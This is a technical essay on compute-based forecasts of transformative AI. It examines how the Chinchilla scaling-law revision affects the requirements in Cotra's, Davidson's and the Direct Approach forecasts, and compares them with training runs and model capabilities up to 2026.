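Under the Kaplan rule, the data term of the loss falls only as C^-0.099, so halving it takes about 1,100 times the compute. Under the compute-optimal split, halving the entire reducible loss takes 49 times the compute. The lower the loss a developer wants, the more extra compute the Kaplan rule requires. If developers had scaled up from GPT-3 with Kaplan's exponents, switching to the compute-optimal split would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.7 at ten times GPT-3's compute, 10 at a thousand times and 130 at a million times.

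The worked example in the Direct Approach targets a convincing 5,600-token paper. Training a model to write one would take 4.8 × 10^32 FLOP with the Kaplan split and 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP with the compute-optimal split, about 2,800 times less. The Kaplan run would train 9 × 10^17 parameters on 90 trillion tokens, or one token for every 10,000 parameters. Nearly all of its compute would go toward reducing the model-size term in the loss, which is already close to zero.

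It is doubtful that anyone would have built such a thing, and the factor of 2,800 depends entirely on supposing that they would. Nardo's 45 language models from 2018 to 2022 followed a milder trend, in which data grew as C^0.43. If developers had continued that trend from GPT-3, or had simply kept GPT-3's ratio of 1.7 tokens per parameter, the result would be very different:

| Split continued from GPT-3 | Compute for a 5,600-token paper | Saving from the revision |
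|---|---|---|
| Kaplan rule | 4.8 × 10^32 FLOP | 2,800 × |
| Trend of the 45 models | 7.2 × 10^29 FLOP | 4.2 × |
| 1.7 tokens per parameter | 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP | 1.4 × |
| Compute-optimal | 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP | – |

If the ratio of tokens to parameters is constant, even at a bad value, the saving does not grow with scale. The revision's value at the scale of transformative AI therefore depends mostly on how long developers would have kept following Kaplan and colleagues' rule without the revision, as the rule worked less and less well. PaLM suggests that they had already stopped following it closely. With PaLM's compute budget, the rule would have led to a model with about 2.3 trillion parameters trained on 180 billion tokens, but Google chose a model less than a quarter of that size.

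### Crediting the gain only once

A forecaster who counts the revision as progress needs a requirement that does not already include it. This is easy to get wrong, because the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is now a standard input. A spreadsheet with calculations related to Davidson's model uses the formula

training compute = 3 × h × k × m × p^2

Here p is the number of parameters and h is the horizon length. The forward pass takes k × p FLOP per token, with k set at 1.5 as in Cotra's report, and the factor of 3 adds the backward pass. The model trains on m × p tokens, and the spreadsheet sets m at 20, citing Chinchilla. With k = 2 and h = 1, the formula reduces to 6ND with 20 tokens per parameter. The spreadsheet starts from the compute and solves for p to estimate how many copies of the model the same computers could then run, but the formula can also give the compute required for a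 chosen p.

A requirement calculated like this, with m = 20, is the compute a training run needs when the developer already uses the new ratio. If the forecaster then applies a software multiplier that starts in 2020 and includes the gain from Chinchilla, they count that gain twice.

For the paper-length target, someone who divided the compute-optimal requirement of 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP by the saving of 2,800 would wrongly conclude that 6 × 10^25 FLOP is enough. By the same loss formula, the best model for that budget has a reducible loss of 0.069, while the target requires 0.0166. Its writing would pass for human for about 1,400 tokens, or two pages.

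A forecaster can avoid counting the saving twice in two ways. One is to state the compute requirement for the split between model size and data that developers used in 2020, and credit the saving when the new rule appears. The other is to state the requirement for the new ratio and leave the revision out of the software multiplier. In Davidson's results, raising the requirement a thousandfold from 10^33 FLOP, along with slightly widening the gap between partial and full automation, moves the date from 2038 to 2044. At two years per factor of ten, counting PaLM's 1.7-fold saving twice would cause an error of half a year, and counting the 2,800-fold saving twice would cause an error of about seven years.

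Davidson's definition of the requirement makes it harder to say which of the two methods applies to his estimate. He imagines that experts from 2020 get two to five years to experiment with the new quantity of compute and design a training run for it, so "2020 algorithms" aren't limited to the exact recipes of that year. Hoffmann and colleagues published their rule about two years after Kaplan and colleagues, using models with at most 16 billion parameters. Experts with 10^36 FLOP and years to prepare would very probably have noticed that their models were trained on too little data. On that reading, 2020 algorithms already include the better split between parameters and data, so the revision doesn't count as later progress and the saving is a factor of 1, whatever the formula gives for a literal continuation of the Kaplan rule.

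Davidson's framework also leaves out the revision's greater demand for training data. Its inputs are software and compute, with no supply of text or training environments that could run short, and he lists this omission as a limitation. In such a model, a better split of compute between parameters and data can only help. However, the run that reaches GPT-3's loss with the least compute needs 2.6 times as much text as OpenAI used.

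### What the measurements credit to the revision

The estimates of savings so far all come from a formula. Two studies have tried to measure how fast language model algorithms improve, and each also gives a figure for the switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected test results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, on two collections of Wikipedia articles and one of older text, mostly news. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let the effective number of parameters and tokens grow exponentially with the year of publication. If a model from 2022 predicts text better than a model from 2018 with the same number of parameters and training tokens, the regression attributes the difference to algorithms. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months,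 with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this trend would make algorithms about 22,000 times as efficient, while the compute used for training grew about a millionfold.

They caution that no later model in their data matches an earlier one with 22,000 times less compute, and that some of the innovations may only help at large scale. They give the Chinchilla revision as an example of a gain that depends on scale, and in an appendix they estimate that gain at 1.75 times for a model like GPT-2 and 4 times for one like PaLM.

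The revision's saving is probably not part of the measured factor of 22,000, because the regression already includes each model's parameters (N) and tokens (D). If a developer uses the same methods with a smaller model and more text, the lower loss shows up mostly as the effect of a different N and D, and very little as the effect of a later year. A forecaster who combines this trend with a requirement based on 20 tokens per parameter is therefore mostly safe from counting the revision twice. Comparing the saving with the trend is still a fair guide to its size. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 4 is 14 percent of 22,000, equal to about a year and a half of ordinary progress, and PaLM's 1.7 under the refit is about 5 percent, equal to about half a year.

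Ho and colleagues also made a cruder comparison that does include the effect of splitting compute better between model size and training data. They looked for later models that matched an earlier model's performance and compared the total compute used to train them. Depending on the earlier model, the compute needed to match it halved every 6 to 15 months. That range is too wide to show whether better splits made a difference.

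In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations make up the factor of 22,000. They trained small transformers and removed recent improvements one by one, such as newer activation functions, normalization and optimizers. Most of these reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the improvements together, including the switch to the transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at this scale, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

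They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that language modellers mostly used before 2017, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's loss fell faster with compute (an exponent of 0.093 against 0.067), so its advantage kept growing. It needed a factor of 7.9 less compute for a modest target and 29 less for a harder one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, their account of progress since the LSTM looks like this:

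| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer with the Kaplan split | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan split to Chinchilla split | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The total is very uncertain. It ranges from 485 to about 36,000 if the difference between the two exponents varies by a quarter in either direction.

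Gundlach and colleagues calculated the factor of 3.7 rather than measuring it. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula is true, worked out the loss of a model that follows the Kaplan rule exactly, and calculated how much less compute the best split needs to reach that loss. They used the constants from 2022. With the refitted constants, the same calculation gives 2.4, or 11 percent of the total. The total would stay at 3,360, since it comes from their experiments with LSTMs and well-balanced transformers, and the difference would be attributed to the transformer. They say they don't know which recipe many developers followed.

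That last point matters more at larger scale. For PaLM's budget, their formula gives a saving of 26, although Ho and colleagues have 4. Gundlach and colleagues apply the Kaplan rule directly. Ho and colleagues instead minimize the 2020 paper's equation for the loss, as Dewey did, which gives a less lopsided split and a saving close to 4:

| Split of PaLM's budget | Parameters | Tokens | Saving, 2022 constants | Saving, refit |
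|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Google trained it | 540 billion | 780 billion | 3.6 × | 1.7 × |
| Kaplan's loss equation | 565 billion | 750 billion | 3.8 × | 1.8 × |
| Kaplan's direct rule | 2.3 trillion | 180 billion | 26 × | 10 × |

The split Google chose is very close to the one from the loss equation, so a factor of about 2 is the better estimate of the compute saved for the models developers built. A factor above 10 applies only to a policy that nobody followed at that scale.

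Davidson multiplies software by compute as if the two were independent, but a single software multiplier is doubtful if large gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues argue that part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from old discoveries that help more as compute budgets grow, and that it would slow down if budgets stopped growing. The apparent rate also depends on the baseline. The same series of mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63 percent a year against an LSTM but not at all against an ordinary modern transformer, over which its advantage is a constant factor of 2. Similarly, the Chinchilla revision saves more compute every year relative to a developer who keeps to the Kaplan rule, but saves nothing relative to one who already trains at 20 tokens per parameter.

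### How much of Cotra's error the revision explains

Cotra assumed in 2020 that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year. Scott Alexander's review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) identifies this as the main reason why her forecast came out too late. The figures in the review come from John Crox's 2025 assessment of Davidson's model, which relied on data from Epoch AI:

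| Growth per year | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 × | 3.0 × |
| Effective compute in total | 3.6 × | 10.7 × |

Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute, but they didn't account for training runs getting longer. Algorithmic progress explains about three-quarters of the shortfall in their forecasts of effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the forecast date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

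Cotra's assumed growth of 1.3 times a year compounds to a factor of 3.7 from 2020 to 2025, while growth of 3.0 times a year compounds to 243. The assumption was therefore too low by a factor of 65 over five years. The revision came out in the middle of this period and may explain part of the gap. If it saved a factor of 1.7, it accounts for about an eighth of the gap on a logarithmic scale and leaves a factor of 38 to explain. Its share could be somewhat larger because compute budgets grew. At a thousand times GPT-3's compute, the saving is a factor of 2.4 compared with the trend of Nardo's 45 models, which would be a fifth of the gap. The revision would explain about half the gap only if the saving were measured against a strict Kaplan rule, which gives a factor of 10.

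The revision may explain even less than an eighth of the gap. The observed rate of 3.0 a year is close to the 2.8 a year implied by the eight-month halving time in Ho and colleagues' regression. If the observed rate comes from that regression, it excludes most of what developers gained by splitting compute better between parameters and data, and the revision explains almost none of the gap. Most of the models in the regression also date from before 2022, so algorithms were improving quickly well before Chinchilla was published.

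A larger part of the error came from a deliberate choice. Cotra's main source was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, halved every 16 months, or growth of 68 percent a year. She lowered this rate to about 30 percent because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Over five years, this discount alone lowers the estimated progress by a factor of 3.6, twice what the revision saved on PaLM. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her model. Alexander explains the rest of the error by saying that matching AlexNet was an easy task where the simple improvements had run out, while the frontier of AI still had plenty of room to improve.

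The saving contributes even less to the change in forecast dates. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a 1.7-fold saving accounts for about three months of the 13 years by which Crox's corrections moved Davidson's forecast.

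## What models trained since 2022 show about the estimates

Most developers no longer train their models at the Chinchilla ratio. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, and the 8-billion version on the same amount, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. These choices are consistent with the rule, which minimizes only training compute. A company that serves a model to many users also pays to run it, and a smaller model costs less to run.

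### Why developers train past the optimum

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of running the model to the calculation. A developer who wants to reach a given loss, and expects users to process D_use tokens over the model's lifetime, should minimize

6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_use

The second term is the cost of the forward passes, the only ones a finished model needs. The more use the developer expects, the smaller the model should be, and extra training makes up for the lost size. In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects 2 trillion tokens of use. Training a 7-billion model for longer saves 17 percent of the total compute. (The calculation uses the faulty constants from 2022, as Besiroglu and colleagues point out, so the percentages are approximate.)

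The 2024 refit shows how much extra compute Meta used by training smaller models on more data. For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the size term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.032, which gives a reducible loss of 0.113. The run that reaches that loss with the least compute would train 186 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens and take 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.7 times as much. The smaller model uses 2.3 × 10^11 fewer FLOP for every token it processes, so the savings equal the extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, and at that rate it takes less than three months to reach 11 trillion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took 5.5 times the minimum compute needed to reach its loss.

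A compute requirement based on the optimal split is therefore a minimum, and a developer who plans to run many copies of a transformative model will probably use somewhat more compute to train it. A factor of 1.7 hardly matters to a forecast. But putting Llama 3's ratio of 214 tokens per parameter into Cotra's formula would be a mistake, because it would raise her requirement to eleven times what the Chinchilla rule gives, even though most of the additional tokens serve to make the model cheaper to run.

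Sardana and colleagues also tested whether such long training works. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling throughout, although only the smallest model reached 10,000. Formulas fitted to runs with ordinary token-to-parameter ratios overestimated the benefit of the additional data. Llama 3's actual loss may therefore be higher than the refit predicts, in which case Meta used more than 1.7 times the minimum compute needed to reach that loss.

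Their refitted constants are worrying for the Direct Approach. The irreducible loss ranged from 0.17 to 1.45, depending on which runs they included. With the constants from all their runs, the worked example of a convincing 5,600-token paper would take about 2 × 10^38 FLOP, compared with 1.7 × 10^29 under the 2024 refit. The higher figure deserves little trust because it extrapolates from very small models. Sardana and colleagues also found that no version of the formula fitted their smallest model's longest runs. But a billionfold disagreement between two fits of the same equation is a reason to doubt any forecast whose target loss is so close to the irreducible loss.

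### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of the largest open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) now use a mixture of experts, which processes each token with only some of the model's parameters. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), this is the main way developers increase a model's capacity without a matching increase in its running cost. Since 6ND counts only the active parameters, the ratio of tokens to parameters can be calculated with either the active or the total number of parameters.

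The table's figures for the newer models come from *Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The figures for Trinity Large come from *UberWeb*.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per parameter overall | Pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
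| Llama 3, small | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3, large | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 16 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion (13 billion) | 17 trillion | 1,308 | 43 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | 32 trillion | 2,462 | 113 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
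| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 673 | 21 | 9.7 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of training tokens to total parameters almost exactly matches the Chinchilla ratio, but this is probably a coincidence, because the 2022 experiments behind the Chinchilla ratio used models in which every parameter processes every token. The total parameter count is also a poor measure of size. The research model in *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) has 69 billion parameters, but 31 billion of them belong to embeddings for short sequences of tokens, and the model mostly looks these embeddings up rather than computing with them.

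Researchers who still use the rule of 20 tend to apply it to active parameters. In the experiments of *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), models with 82 million active parameters all train on 1.6 billion tokens, whether they have 82 million parameters in total or 765 million. The study finds that mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data, so repeating text may relieve a data shortage less than the earlier experiments suggested.

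The choice between the two parameter counts matters for a forecast that fixes performance. The refit gives a reducible loss of 0.116 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's active parameters and 0.051 with all its parameters. At a slowdown factor of 53, a human judge would need about 800 tokens to recognise the model's writing if the first loss is right, and about 1,800 if the second is. The true figure may lie between them, but it can't be found from the formula.

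Cotra's method has a related difficulty. She assumed that a model uses 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 0.06. A model that takes as much compute to run as a brain could therefore have dozens of times as many parameters as she supposed. Anyone estimating model size this way has to decide whether the brain should determine the compute or the number of parameters.

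### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers now put their models through a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program or another model scores the answers. Each token takes about 2N FLOP to generate and another 6N if the model learns from it. The ratios above exclude these tokens. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models this way for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained one model to imitate them all.

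The additional compute is easy to add to a forecast, but it is harder to account for reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

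Epoch AI gives o3 a similar score, 147, on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a gap of 22 points equals about a year and a half of progress. Epoch AI also finds that reasoning models brought a one-time jump on most of its measures and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

In Sardana and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, loss predicted benchmark results very well. Those models, like the ones used to fit the Chinchilla formula, had only been pretrained.

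### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI companies use the loss, also called log-perplexity, as a shared measure of progress on which they could base safety standards.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR, an AI evaluation organisation where Cotra now works. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The factor depends on how one fits the trend, and METR now gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

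A scaling law with steadily growing inputs predicts the opposite, so something other than steady scaling must have happened. If compute grows fivefold a year, the refit's exponent implies that the reducible loss shrinks by a quarter each year, so each year's drop should be smaller than the last.

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of unused compute. Anthropic's record partly supports this. METR notes that Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat, and it also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the slope since February.

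The measurement is also open to doubt. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some early progress. The test sample is also small. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would have liked to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can use the losses to test a scaling law, because they can't separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

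The losses span a narrow range. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the right next token. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

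To read anything more from these figures, a forecaster needs the floor, and OpenAI's code has a different one from the web text and books in the Chinchilla experiments. The table shows how much depends on it. It assumes that the refit's exponent also holds for code, and compares GPT-4's loss with the loss of 0.76:

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss | Increase in effective compute | Increase in the length of code that passes as human |
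|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 to 0.76 | × 2.7 | × 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 to 0.26 | × 13 | × 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.16 | × 41 | × 1.9 |

Even with the highest of these floors, the length of convincing code only doubles, which seems too small a change to reflect the difference between GPT-4 and a model that does original mathematics.

Loss and capability have also improved at different times. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase reads the chart as showing that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from reasoning and training after pretraining. Loss then started to fall quickly, but the capability indices didn't start rising faster. On Epoch AI's index, the top score for an OpenAI model rose by 3.5 points in the 12 weeks from December 2025 to March 2026, which is about the usual pace. Techkoll reports that METR researchers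 suggest models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. That skill improves benchmark scores, but pretraining loss doesn't measure it.

A forecast that infers capability from loss would therefore have underestimated progress from 2023 to 2025 and perhaps overestimated it in 2026. Lower loss probably still helps, since it gives reinforcement learning a better model to start from. But a target loss can at most indicate how much pretraining would be enough, and models may reach the same abilities with much less.

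### The requirements beside actual training runs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Multiplying GPT-3's training compute by that amount gives about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Grok-3 passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, and the same growth rate from there gives about 2 × 10^27 FLOP for November 2026. Both are rough extrapolations, but an error of a factor of three would change little in what follows.

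The forecasts state their requirements in terms of older algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency has grown threefold a year, a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP is worth about 3 × 10^30 with the algorithms of mid-2020, which is the scale for Cotra and Davidson, and about 1.4 × 10^29 with those of mid-2023, the scale for the Direct Approach. The last column supposes that effective compute keeps growing 15-fold a year (5 × 3), with no limit on money, chips or text:

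| Forecast | Requirement (FLOP) | Multiple of today's effective compute | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 0.003 | passed |
| Direct Approach, 5,600-token paper, 2024 refit | 1.7 × 10^29 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| The same, 2022 constants | 2.1 × 10^31 | 150 | 1.9 |
| Cotra, short horizon | 10^31 | 3 | 0.4 |
| The same, 20 tokens per parameter | 9 × 10^31 | 26 | 1.2 |
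| Direct Approach, Epoch AI's median k-performance, 2024 refit | 3 × 10^32 | 2,100 | 2.8 |
| Cotra, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 9,000 | 3.4 |
| The same, 20 tokens per parameter | 3 × 10^35 | 90,000 | 4.2 |
| Davidson, all cognitive tasks | 10^36 | 290,000 | 4.6 |

At this pace, the ninefold increase that the Chinchilla rule adds to Cotra's anchors equals ten months of progress, and correcting the faulty fit equals almost two years in the paper's example. Both are small compared with the distance between the anchors. The pace is the least reliable part of the calculation. With algorithmic gains of threefold a year since mid-2020, developers would have reached Cotra's thousandfold cap on those gains for the medium-horizon anchor in the autumn of 2026.

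### What the models can do

Models trained with this much compute do original mathematical research. In December 2026, according to Techkoll, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a major open problem about the possible shapes of space.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

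AI also speeds up AI research. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that METR's findings show a much larger speedup than he had expected, and that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought.

Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI, he calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks overstate the length of task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. This is a good reason not to treat a 27-hour benchmark task as three days of an employee's work. The objection doesn't apply to the mathematical results, because they count however tidy the problem was.

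### A brain-sized model as the threshold

None of this required a model near the size Cotra assumed. *Kimi K3*, the model card for Moonshot's largest open-weight model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. The total is about a hundredth of Cotra's 3 × 10^14. At five tokens per subjective second, the model uses about 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, a ten-thousandth of her estimate. The leading companies keep the sizes of their best models secret, but their compute budgets limit how large those models can be. At 20 training tokens per parameter, 3 × 10^27 FLOP is enough to train a model with 5 trillion active parameters, a sixtieth of Cotra's figure. At the higher ratios now common, the same compute would train a smaller model.

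For proving theorems and writing software, more data and practice can make up for a much smaller model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 9,000 times Nardo's generous estimate of the words a person takes in over 50 years. This evidence favours the critics of the fixed-size method, who expected developers to compensate for a smaller network with more training. It does not show whether a much larger network could learn an unfamiliar job from less experience, an ability that Cotra considered nearly essential in 2020.

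The 27-hour tasks fall within Cotra's medium range of horizon lengths, but models learned to do them with about a nine-thousandth of the effective compute she assigned to that anchor. A task's length is not the same as its horizon length, though, because useful feedback can come much sooner than the end of the task. The results suggest that skills learned from quick feedback carry over to longer work, which is one of the shortcuts Cotra had listed.

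### Paper-length imitation as the threshold

According to the refit, a compute-optimal run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP has a reducible loss of 0.034. A judge with a slowdown factor of 53 would need about 2,700 tokens, or four pages, to tell the resulting model's writing from a human's. Including algorithmic progress since 2023 raises this to about eight pages, almost the length of the paper in the example. Today's models fall well short of Epoch AI's higher requirement of nearly four papers.

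A model that solves a famous open problem has made a scientific contribution even if readers can tell that a machine wrote the proof. Reinforcement learning may make models better at mathematics while making their writing less like a human's, because it rewards correct answers rather than resemblance to human text. This fits Barnett and Besiroglu's description of their result as a soft upper bound. It also means that a model's failure to pass for human over the length of a paper would be weak evidence about whether AI could transform science.

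The models do not yet show which compute requirement was right, because people disagree about what would count as transformative AI. A disproof in topology does not meet Karnofsky's definition, however hard it was to find. Cotra adopted a lower standard in 2022, the automation of most machine-learning research and engineering, but Davidson's and Naam's readings of the evidence imply quite different answers about how far AI is from meeting it.

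The evidence counts most against the lifetime anchor, since developers have passed it several hundredfold in effective compute without a transformation on Karnofsky's scale. Even that is weak evidence if businesses and laboratories need years to put a capable model to use. Developers would refute the higher anchors by producing transformative AI with less compute than estimated. Someone who counts the automation of AI research as transformative could conclude that this had happened years earlier than someone who waits for the effect on economic growth.
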